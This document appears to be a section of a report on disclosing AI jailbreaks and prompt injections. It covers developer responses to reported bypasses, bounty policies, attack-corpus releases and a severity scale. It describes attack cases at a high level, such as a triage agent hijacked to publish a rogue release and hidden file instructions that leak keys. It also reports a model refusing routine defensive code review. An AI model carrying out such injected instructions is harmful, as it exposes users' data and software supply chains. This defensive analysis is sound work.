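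Either version would measure only what attackers do with a corpus. To find out whether publication prevents more attacks than it causes, researchers would also have to follow companies that run real agents and record which of them used the corpus and how many attacks then succeeded.

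## How AI developers respond when an attack is reported or published

Nobody has followed deployers in that way, but developers, researchers and journalists have recorded, with dates, what happened after someone reported an attack on an AI system. The responses range from a patch within half an hour to an automated email. They seem to depend less on how dangerous the attack was than on how much trouble ignoring it would have caused the company.

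### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It released Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work, and Fable 5 to the general public with stronger safeguards. These safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers, which Anthropic set to block help with finding or exploiting software flaws.

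Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around the classifiers and told Anthropic privately. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, and he did that day.

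On 12 June, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. The Commerce Department then imposed export controls that required Anthropic to get government approval before letting any foreign national use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

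Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws), read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but did much of the same work while making ordinary repairs. The flaws in the code were already public or planted by the researchers, who needed several manual steps to turn the model's answers into test scripts. She considered this routine defensive work and thought that blocking it would make the model worse at fixing bugs.

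Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same flaws, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a different account, claiming that Anthropic's chief executive refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). A person familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the demand came without warning. Both may be true, since a company that disputes a finding and has 90 minutes to act on it could well refuse. Officials may also have been worried about a China-linked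 group, which they suspected had gained access to Mythos, according to a Semafor report cited by Tom's Hardware. Anthropic replied that nobody had raised this in the talks about the bypass.

Sacks argued that any bypass leading to a cyberweapon must be serious. He judged the bypass by the most the underlying model could do, whereas Anthropic judged it by what it gave users that other models would not. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports an official saying that the administration did not see other models as national security threats. That makes sense if officials feared what Mythos could do without safeguards, but not if they feared what the Amazon researchers had obtained.

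Anthropic's test is the better guide to how much harm this technique could do, and the same comparison determines how much danger a published attack adds. Almost nobody could check the result, because Amazon's paper stayed private. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read it, and security professionals signed an open letter against the controls without having seen the paper.

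Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so Moussouris was right about the drawback, although Anthropic did block the technique. Attackers probably lost very little, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which can find the same flaws. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would work against attackers who adapted to it.

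Anthropic did not publish the increase in false alarms, which could easily matter more than the 99% of attacks the classifier stops. In a hypothetical example, people send the model a million coding requests a day, and 100 of them use the technique. The classifier stops 99 of those. If it also flags an extra 0.5% of the harmless requests, it interrupts about 5,000 legitimate requests a day.

### A report that drew only an automated reply

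In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI), the company behind the Grok models, about a universal jailbreak, using the address listed in its bounty programme for reporting problems with its models. The email included screenshots of harmful answers, among them redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the only response was automated. This is the reporter's own account, and the company may have changed its model without telling Barton-Cooper.

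Barton-Cooper's finding looks far more dangerous than Amazon's, but no cabinet secretary took it up. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also see the effect of outside pressure in the differences between Anthropic's own programmes. After the Fable 5 episode, the company opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other developers about it, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The company's programme for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons jailbreaks allows none of this.

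Pressure may be only part of the explanation. Instructions for a weapon stay dangerous after the developer blocks the jailbreak that produced them, while a software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once users have patched it. This is a good reason to keep the harmful answers secret, but a weaker reason to forbid researchers from saying that a jailbreak existed.

### Flaws in coding agents

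Cline is an open source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a second AI agent, built on Claude, to sort problem reports on the project's public page. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) explains that this agent had broad privileges and that anyone with a GitHub account could hijack it through prompt injection.

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, followed up several times and heard nothing. He published it on 9 February, and Cline patched it within 30 minutes, according to AI Productivity. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that an unknown attacker exploited the same flaw on 17 February to release an unauthorised version of Cline. For about eight hours, every developer who updated Cline's command-line version also installed another AI agent they had not asked for.

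An attack could succeed eight days after the patch because the flaw had exposed the credentials Cline used to publish its software, and removing the vulnerable agent did not cancel any credentials already copied. The attacker may have taken them before the patch, or Cline may not have replaced them all. Cline later changed how it authorises releases.

This case supports both sides of the disclosure debate. Cline acted within half an hour of publication, after private messages had failed to prompt action for almost six weeks, which supports the view that vendors respond to publicity. But publication may also have shown the attacker what to do. The timing fits, although someone could have found the flaw independently during the 50 days it was open. If Cline had answered the first message, it could have fixed the agent and replaced its credentials before the flaw was published.

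Four months earlier, the security company Mindgard had also privately reported to Cline that instructions hidden in a source code file could make its coding agent leak secret keys. Mindgard's *Cline Bot AI Coding Agent Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection and DNS* (2025) lists the report on 27 August 2025 and publication on 18 November, but no fix.

| Case | Private report | Publication | Fix |
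|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass of Claude Fable 5 | Between 9 and 11 June 2026 | Paper kept private | New classifier in place by 1 July 2026 |
| Universal jailbreak of an xAI model | October 2025 | Existence revealed in August 2026, without the method | None known |
| Cline's agent for sorting problem reports | 1 January 2026 | 9 February 2026 | Within 30 minutes of publication |
| Cline's coding agent | 27 August 2025 | 18 November 2025 | None listed |

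These cases are not a fair sample, because people write more about reports that went badly than about flaws a developer quietly fixed within a week. But more than one company has neglected reports. In August 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a series of flaws in well-known AI agents, with notes on how each vendor had responded. Willison observes in *The Summer of Johann* that vendors had fixed some of the flaws but left an "alarming number" unfixed after private reports.

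### What vendors' policies accept

In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for published rules on reporting flaws at 264 companies from the market research firm Gartner's lists of AI products. They found no reporting channel at 96 companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

The study sorted the companies into three groups. The 46 "proactive" companies (reported as 16%, but closer to 17%) explained how to report AI flaws, though eight of them only pointed to a separate address or form that paid no rewards. Another 115 (44%) were "silent", which meant they accepted reports of flaws but had no policy on AI. The remaining 103 (39%) were labeled "restrictive", but only seven of them refused reports about AI. The other 96 had no channel for reporting flaws, so the label overstates how hostile the group was.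 A company without an AI policy may still fix AI flaws. The maker of the coding tool Cursor, for example, had no such policy but had fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code.

Whether a policy accepts an attack depends heavily on how the policy describes it.

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
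| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |

The 27% of policies that accept jailbreaks in the survey are therefore three out of eleven. Most of the 264 companies had no stated position. Google excluded jailbreaks even though Piao and colleagues counted it among the companies most supportive of AI reports. It argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be infeasible.

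The first of these reasons doesn't apply to prompt injection, where the victim is someone other than the attacker, so more companies will consider a collection of attacks that make agents leak data than a collection of jailbreaks. Describing an attack by the damage it does also helps, because a vendor that excludes "prompt injection" as a category may still accept a report that a stranger can read its customers' files.

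Vendors have sometimes taken years to add a published type of attack to their reporting policies. In 2016, researchers published the first attack that copied a model by using its answers. No vendor listed such attacks as reportable until 2023, when Google and Microsoft did. The delay was much shorter for jailbreaks and prompt injection, which became famous soon after ChatGPT was released.

The survey covers policies up to August 2025, and at least one important policy has changed since, with Anthropic's programme for Fable 5. It also records what companies promise, which may differ from what they do. Gartner's lists omit most small firms that build chatbots or agents from ready-made parts. A preliminary check by Piao and colleagues suggested that such firms had not adopted policies on AI flaws.

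### Reporting one attack to many developers

Many attacks work on several developers' models, so someone who reports an attack responsibly may have to report it many times. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents, run by developers, security agencies and public databases. Their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Three systems accepted anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations after receiving a report.

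Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same weakness. Only the CERT/CC and Google reporting forms asked whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, although the people who handle reports said they needed to know this to decide which reports were urgent.

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that notifying a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. The team built FLARE-AI to reduce this work. A reporter fills in up to 30 fields, six of them required, and the system produces one standard report that it can send to every affected organisation. When it launched on 1 July 2026, the system was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU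 Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, reports can go to CERT/CC, which can look for the same weakness in other products and issue CVE numbers.

All this makes it harder to share an attack corpus privately. A researcher may have to fill in a dozen forms, several of them for companies that exclude jailbreaks. Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that companies often build AI models into products without telling the public, so even a well-run coordinator would miss some deployers.

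### Confidentiality, grading and liability

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, but only from people who have been accepted into a programme and have signed a confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote terms that forbid Anthropic's participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without Anthropic's consent. OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover every prompt, answer and finding. Participants can't be sure they are allowed to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

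A developer has good reason to require that a jailbreak be kept secret until it is blocked, but in software such secrecy usually ends after a few months. A researcher who wants to publish eventually can't join the programme, and many companies offer no other way to report. Google, for example, directs people to a feedback button that has no space for describing a method and sends no acknowledgement. Many jailbreakers simply post their findings on X. Strict confidentiality terms may therefore cause some of the unannounced publication they are meant to prevent. They also keep some attacks out of public corpora, because researchers who have accepted the terms can't later contribute the attacks they cover.

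Developers also decide how serious each report is, often by criteria they don't publish. They have a reason to underrate severity, since admitting to a universal jailbreak is embarrassing and a high rating may require them to pay a reward. Gleave, whose organisation FAR.AI tests models for several leading developers, reports that they listen but dispute severity and set their own timetables for fixes.

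People who report attacks have the opposite incentive, because a higher grade brings them more money and attention. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic found no evidence that an alleged jailbreak of Fable 5 posted on X had defeated the model's strongest safeguards. That finding may have been accurate or just convenient for Anthropic, and readers had no neutral party to ask. Anthropic and several partners have since proposed a common scale for grading cyber jailbreaks.

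A developer's first assessment of a report can also be wrong. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes reporting that ChatGPT had leaked private data between users. OpenAI's programme reopened the report, gave it the highest priority, paid $2,000 and marked the flaw as fixed. Uzonyi calls the earlier handling a triage failure. The report was hard to assess partly because a model can invent private-looking data, so a real leak may resemble a hallucination.

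Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may partly explain why some developers don't respond to reports. A developer that acknowledges a report creates a record that it knew of the danger, which a victim could use to show negligence. Legal scholars have warned of this incentive since 2024, but there is no direct evidence that any developer has ignored a report because of it. Ignoring a report offers little legal protection if the reporter keeps copies of the emails, because they can show that the developer was told.

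Researchers risk legal action because testing whether a model will produce harmful answers usually breaks its terms of use, and promises not to sue people who report flaws may not cover jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues found such promises in 67% of policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not.

### Whether anyone can fix these attacks

OpenAI has said that security problems in models are a poor fit for bug bounties because nobody can fix them one at a time. The history of prompt injection gives this some support. The company Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. According to Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities*, the weakness was still there months later, when other people found it and made it widely known on Twitter. Publicity did not produce a complete fix either. Miessler, in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, recalls OpenAI's chief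 executive, Sam Altman, saying that a solution would need a fundamental advance in computer science.

In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025), the security researcher Michael Bargury argues that privately reporting individual prompts is pointless. He says that blocking one prompt does little to protect users, because another appears within a day or so, and that calling the problem fixed gives them false confidence. Every agent involves a trade-off between what it can do for its user and what an attacker could do with it. Public demonstrations show people which trade-off a vendor has chosen. Cox, whom Miessler answered, started from the same premise but opposed publication.

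Bargury compares prompt injections to malware. Security companies share information about new malware publicly instead of reporting each sample to Microsoft or Apple. He notes that they usually share a hash, a short code that identifies a file without letting anyone run it. A hash of an attack string would be almost useless, because changing one word produces a different hash. To recognise reworded versions, defenders need the string itself or a filter trained on it. The comparison therefore supports sharing ways to detect attacks more strongly than it supports publishing attacks that work.

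Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty programme for a different reason. It says that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Peng and colleagues provide good evidence for this with a filter they retrained on one example of each technique, as does Anthropic with a new classifier that was ready within three weeks. Neither result covers adaptive attacks, though.

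Google and its critics are discussing different goals: blocking a known class of attack, which can take days or weeks, and making a model resist every class, which may be impossible. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* acknowledges that probably no developer can achieve perfect resistance. The company tries to ensure that each jailbreak unlocks very little or takes substantial resources to find.

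There are signs of progress towards that more modest goal. 0DIN, a bug bounty firm that buys jailbreaks, keeps a stock of known ones and tries them on new models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5 at launch. The firm had only days to test Fable 5 before Anthropic switched it off, so 11 is a minimum. If the count is roughly right, Anthropic had stopped most of these jailbreaks from working within two generations, but had still released a model on which some known attacks worked.

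Developers can also respond by restricting what an agent can do. Thacker (2025) argues in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that the flaw usually lies in what the agent is allowed to do after reading a malicious instruction. For example, if an attacker tricks an email assistant into sending a summary of the mailbox to an outside website, its developer can forbid all web requests, ask the user to approve each one, or let the assistant open only links that the user supplied. The injection may still trick the model, but the data stays where it is.

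Each of these changes makes the assistant less useful, and people who have to approve every request may start clicking without reading. But the changes would stop many attack strings at once, including ones nobody has written yet. Anthropic has taken a similar approach with its coding agent, Claude Code. Its bounty terms on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, describe a broad repair of the step where users approve commands. Until that repair is finished, the company may close new reports of bypasses as duplicates.

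Bargury and Thacker agree on more than their titles suggest, since both want vendors to hear about weaknesses in an agent's design. A researcher can describe those weaknesses publicly without releasing a working attack string. If a vendor doubts that a weakness is real and wants to see the string, the researcher can share it privately.

### Who is able to install a fix

Because Fable 5 is a hosted model, the new classifier protected every user at once. Anthropic also keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, so it can look for earlier uses of a technique after someone reports it.

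A developer has no such control over a model whose weights people have downloaded. Classifiers do little to prevent jailbreaks of these models, because they run alongside the model and whoever operates it can leave them out. Luta Security raised the same problem with the export controls, which had no effect on foreign open-weight models. Moussouris expected those models to match Fable 5 within months.

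With prompt injection, by contrast, the person running the downloaded model is usually the potential victim and wants protection. They can add a filter or restrict the agent's tools, but only if they know about the danger, and a private report to the model's developer does not guarantee that they will.

A deployer's agent can also be unsafe when it runs on a well-defended hosted model. Cline's agent for sorting problem reports ran on Claude. Anthropic could have made Claude better at resisting injections, but only Cline could remove the broad privileges it had given the agent or replace its own publishing credentials. Cline's maintainers did not answer the person who tried to report the problem.

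## How existing collections are released, and what each arrangement gives up

Some researchers publish their whole collection of attacks, and others publish only scores. Most choose something in between, so they have to decide which defenders won't get the attacks. A deployer that researchers don't contact can test its agent only with released attacks.

### Open releases

Nguyen and colleagues published all of INFUSE, which consists of 40 tasks, 56 attack templates, the software that plants and replays the attacks, and records of what the agents did. The licence lets anyone use the code for any purpose. They acknowledge that people could adapt the attacks for misuse, but point out that the attacks run in an isolated environment where stolen data never reaches an attacker, and that they released fixed templates, not a model trained to write new ones.

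The isolation protects whoever runs the benchmark, but anyone can still copy a template and replace the dummy address with a real one. Leaving out an attack-writing model limits misuse more, but other researchers have already released programs that write attacks, so an attacker can combine one with INFUSE's tasks.

Openness has already proved useful for checking the results. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each attack had succeeded, and in a sample of runs it missed 24 of the 60 successes that human annotators found. The sample was chosen to include many disputed runs, so the judge probably does better overall. Anyone who doubts the published success rates can rescore the recorded runs with a better judge, without paying to repeat them. But Anthropic has retired Claude 3 Haiku, so nobody can repeat its runs or test it without attacks, which the team had not yet done.

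Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) released the data from *AgentDrift* but not the prompts and scripts that generated it, because they did not want to hand out a ready-made attack generator. The corpus contains 12,536 synthetic records of agents at work, 5,536 of which include a successful injection. Each step has a label, so that a detector can learn where an injection entered and which actions it corrupted. Anyone may use the corpus if they credit its source. The researchers argue that the labels help defenders more than the attack text helps attackers, who can get any instruction-following model to write something equivalent.

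That argument is convincing for this corpus. A language model wrote both the attacks and the agents' responses, so a "successful" injection is one that succeeded in the story the model wrote. Nobody has tried the strings on a real agent, and an attacker who downloads them can't tell which would work. The argument is much weaker for LLMail-Inject or the Gray Swan attacks. People made hundreds of thousands of attempts to find those, and an attacker can't learn which ones beat a real model by asking a chatbot.

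Withholding the scripts probably protects little, because the paper describes the procedure in enough detail for researchers to rebuild it, and attackers can read the same description. It also makes flaws in the corpus harder to fix. In four of the corpus's five subject areas, most of the invented users and companies appear only in attacked records or only in the others. A program that looked up these names, without reading what the agent did, could tell the two kinds of record apart 86.1% of the time, compared with 55.8% for always giving the more common answer. Pinjari and Saint-Germain found and reported this fault themselves. Other researchers can work around it by replacing the names in the public data, but to generate a corrected corpus without the scripts, they have to rebuild the process or wait for the next version.

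### Gray Swan's divided release

Dziemian and colleagues published the scenarios and scoring software from the later Gray Swan contest but withheld the attack strings, except for 95 that worked against the open-weight model Qwen3 VL 235B and failed against every closed model. Developers that helped with the contest received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones. The British and American government AI institutes received everything. Anyone else can write their own attacks for the scenarios, or ask Gray Swan to run its full set of 2,679 attacks.

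Dividing attacks by the model they beat gives each developer the attacks it most obviously needs, but it can leave out some of the most useful. The attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 were also most likely to work on other models. Under the stated terms, Anthropic and the two institutes receive these attacks, but OpenAI receives them only if Gray Swan also counts the results of its later tests on OpenAI's models. The paper names OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta as partners but not Google, so Google may not have received even the attacks on its own Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was the easiest model to attack.

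The choice of the 95 public attacks has a similar drawback. It protects customers of closed models, whose developers could have added a defence centrally, but exposes people who run Qwen, because nobody can install a fix for them. Defenders of closed models also learn little from attacks that their models had already resisted.

The private attacks are less private than the terms suggest. Hundreds of contestants know the attacks they wrote, including the one person who wrote the most reusable group. Gray Swan also sent almost the whole set to every model to see which attacks would transfer. When the model was closed, the strings passed through its developer's servers, so the developer could in principle have recorded attacks that Gray Swan never formally shared with it. Gray Swan's offer to test a company's agent on request carries the same risk, because the company can log every string that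 arrives unless Gray Swan runs the agent on its own machines.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports results from 17 benchmarks but keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. For example, it puts the chance of breaking a model's chemical weapons safeguards in one attempt at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. A deployer choosing between the two models can use those figures without seeing any attacks, but it has to trust Gray Swan's scoring and learns nothing about how its own agent would behave. The items will stay out of training data only if developers don't train on the test traffic they receive.

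### What an access form checks

Gated release is meant to give defenders access and keep attackers out. How well it works depends on what the gatekeeper verifies, which is often very little.

*JBRL robustness eval*, a dataset on the AI platform Hugging Face, contains jailbreaks and the harmful answers they produced. A model trained as an attacker wrote the jailbreaks for the 179 weapons requests in ClearHarm. To download the dataset, visitors have to log in, share contact details and agree to use the files only for evaluating and improving safety. The page restricts access to "authorized defensive-security research" but does not mention any review of applicants or identify who authorises the research. A criminal could therefore meet the stated requirements by creating an account and accepting the conditions.

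Even so, the form probably keeps out crawlers that collect training data for AI models, which reduces the risk that models will absorb the attacks. It also leaves a list of people to contact if the data turn out to be faulty, and it may deter people who are merely curious. But it is weak protection for answers about weapons.

In *Prompt Injection Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability*, Gosmar and Dahl (2026) tested a chain of three AI agents against 301 injection prompts from ten families of attack. They released the software openly but set narrower limits on access to the prompts, which they offer only to academic researchers who ask. A university affiliation is easy to check but doesn't show what someone intends to do. The rule also excludes security staff at companies and independent researchers such as Munirathinam, whose tests of an open source detector depended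 on public collections.

Readers without the prompts can try to rebuild the set, because Gosmar and Dahl printed samples and described how they made the rest. A rebuilt set would not reproduce their results exactly. Their system reuses a stored response when a new prompt closely resembles an earlier one, which let it skip 376 of 903 calls to a model. That figure depends on how much the 301 prompts resemble one another, so with a different set the system could skip far more or far fewer calls. Gosmar and Dahl also report that no prompt caused a high-risk breach, but a reader without the prompts has trouble telling whether the defence was strong or the attacks were weak.

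The bug bounty firm 0DIN lets anyone download and reuse the records it publishes, but limits what most of them contain. *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective* (Thal, 2026) describes a weekly release in which most records state only the kind of weakness a researcher found, the model it was found in, and the harm it could do. For a small number that have passed an internal review, 0DIN adds the prompt, the model's answer, versions adapted to particular industries, and patterns for detecting the attack.

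The plain records come close to what small deployers need, which is a warning that doesn't explain how to carry out the attack. A clinic that runs a chatbot can learn that its model has a reported weakness and ask its supplier about it. The fuller records include detection patterns that save defenders work, but they also include industry versions of the prompt, so attackers don't have to adapt it to a hospital or a bank themselves. Thal does not explain how 0DIN decides which records are safe to release in full. 0DIN also puts the fuller records into its Threat Feed, a product for security teams, so it has a commercial interest in what it releases and when.

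| Collection | Who can test with the attacks | Who is left out | How attacks could leak | Whether outsiders can reproduce the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INFUSE | Anyone | Nobody | Already public | Yes, except on models that developers have retired |
| AgentDrift | Anyone building a detector | People who need attacks that work on a live agent | Already public | Yes for detector scores, only roughly for the corpus itself |
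| Gray Swan's contest | Partner developers and two government institutes, or others through Gray Swan | Small deployers and independent researchers, unless Gray Swan agrees to test for them | Through contestants, recipients or the logs of tested models | Only by the institutes and Gray Swan |
| Gray Swan's private benchmarks | Gray Swan | Everyone else | Mainly through the logs of tested models | No |
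| Jailbreaks behind a Hugging Face form | Anyone who accepts the conditions | People who won't share contact details | Any recipient can repost them | Outsiders can rescore the stored answers |
| 301 prompts on request | Academics | Companies and independent researchers | Any recipient can repost them | Only with the original prompts |
| 0DIN's weekly release | Anyone, for the approved records | People who need the remaining prompts | Approved prompts are already public | Only for the approved records |

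Stricter checks would keep out more attackers, but a gate also weakens as it admits more defenders. Suppose that each recipient of a private collection has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, through carelessness, theft or a deliberate post. If the recipients are independent, the chance that at least one of r recipients leaks it is

1 − 0.99ʳ

The chance of a leak is then about 5% with five recipients, 39% with 50 and 99% with 500. A handful of large developers could plausibly keep a collection secret for years. Reaching small deployers would take hundreds or thousands of recipients, and restricted access on that scale probably can't prevent a leak, though it can delay one, which is useful if defenders use the time.

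### Scoring a jailbreak before and after release

Deciding how strict a gate should be requires some measure of how dangerous an attack is. In July 2026, after the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale for jailbreaks that get a model to help with hacking. It has five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4: none, low, medium, high and critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

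An assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions and adds up the points.

Capability gain is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available, such as scanners and public exploit libraries. A jailbreak gets the top score, 4, if it either produces expert-quality work or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences. The score is lower if the model produces many answers and only an expert can tell which are right.

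Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores zero.

Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack once they know it.

Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the highest score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero.

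Publishing a jailbreak therefore raises its discoverability, and publishing it with a replay script also makes it easier to weaponize. The following example uses invented scores and assumes that each question carries up to four points, with totals of 1–4 counted as low, 5–8 as medium, 9–12 as high and 13–16 as critical.

| What the finder does | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Total | Level |
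|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the jailbreak in confidence | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 | Medium |
| Publishes a description | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 10 | High |
| Publishes it with a replay script | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 13 | Critical |
| Publishes it with a replay script, when public tools can already do the same | 0 | – | – | – | – | None |

The model's behaviour is the same in the first three rows. Releasing the jailbreak in an executable corpus raises its level by two, one because people can now find it and one because the script automates the difficult part. The second increase may be shrinking. If AI agents can turn a written description into a program in half an hour, as they did in *Jailbreak Foundry*, the description alone deserves more than one point for ease of weaponization.

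In the last row, the assessor stops as soon as capability gain scores zero. Without that rule, the other answers would still add up to 10, and the jailbreak would be rated "high". That would be misleading, because an attacker with a free scanner that finds the same flaw gains nothing from a jailbreak that gets an AI model to find it, even if the jailbreak is public, easy and versatile. Anthropic applied the same reasoning to the bypass of Fable 5 when it showed that weaker models could find the same flaws.

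Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else could have done so would have been serious. The same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The severity of a withheld attack can therefore fall over time. A corpus that was too dangerous to release one year may be harmless the next, though its owner would have to score it again to find out.

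The draft leaves some important cases open. It gives the top discoverability score to a jailbreak so easy to find that it might as well be public, and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Anthropic does not say which rule applies when a trusted reporter keeps an easily found jailbreak confidential. The top score seems more sensible, since other people would probably find the jailbreak too, as Rescorla's critics argued about software flaws. The score for capability gain also depends on which existing tools the assessor considers, and a developer grading its own model has a reason to count as many as possible.

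Assessors can raise the final level above the calculated one but can't lower it. They can raise it, for example, when no fix will be available soon, which would apply to most prompt injections. But the scale doesn't really fit prompt injections, because it measures how much hacking expertise the model gives the attacker, whereas someone who hijacks an email assistant gains access to another person's mailbox. A version for agents would have to measure what the hijacked agent can do.

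The scale also measures only danger. It could help a researcher decide which attacks to leave out of a corpus, but two jailbreaks with the same score may differ greatly in how much defenders would learn from them. The scale is still changing. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system in November. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, and resembles CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws.

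### A clearinghouse with an embargo

At present, the finder or the developer usually decides who hears about an attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to decide instead. A researcher would submit a jailbreak once. The clearinghouse would check the researcher's identity, grade the jailbreak on a common scale, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The developers would then have a limited embargo period to respond. When it ended, the researcher could publish with credit and would receive a bounty funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish the number of jailbreaks for each model and how long the fixes took.

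The model for coordinating disclosure is CERT/CC, which has done this for software flaws since 1988. In 2025, Longpre and Appel presented a 34-author paper's plan for a similar body for AI, a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send standard reports to everyone affected. FLARE-AI now does some of that routing, but it does not grade attacks or impose an embargo.

A clearinghouse could improve on how Gray Swan divided its attacks by running a whole corpus on every leading model and sending each developer the attacks that worked on its models, regardless of which model they had first worked on. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that it host shared datasets for training filters, which would give developers one of the main benefits of publication.

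The attack strings could stay secret after the embargo ends. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose confidentiality terms for developers' existing bounty programmes that keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline. Applying the same rule to a corpus would keep the pressure of a deadline, but independent researchers would have no attacks to run.

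The most immediate objection to a clearinghouse is its cost. Gray Swan's transfer test needed about 39,000 runs to try each attack once on 15 models, and repeating each attack five times for a reliable result would have taken nearly 200,000. A clearinghouse would have to run such tests for every large submission and again for important new models. It would also need to pay specialists to judge whether an answer about a weapon or a software exploit was dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave expect the participating developers to fund the bounties. If developers also paid for the grading, the clearinghouse would depend on the companies whose failures it was supposed to publish. Government funding would avoid that conflict but could create another, given how the American government handled the Fable 5 report.

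Delay is another problem. A few weeks may be enough for a jailbreak that a developer can block with a new filter, but there is no obvious time to end an embargo on a prompt injection with no complete fix, so the clearinghouse would have to set a date and keep to it. If half of a corpus's working attacks stopped working every six months, about 71% would still work after a 90-day embargo, so waiting alone would do little to make the corpus less dangerous. Meanwhile, small deployers would be running vulnerable agents without knowing it. The clearinghouse could reduce that harm by immediately announcing which kinds of agent were at risk and which permissions to remove, while withholding the attack strings.

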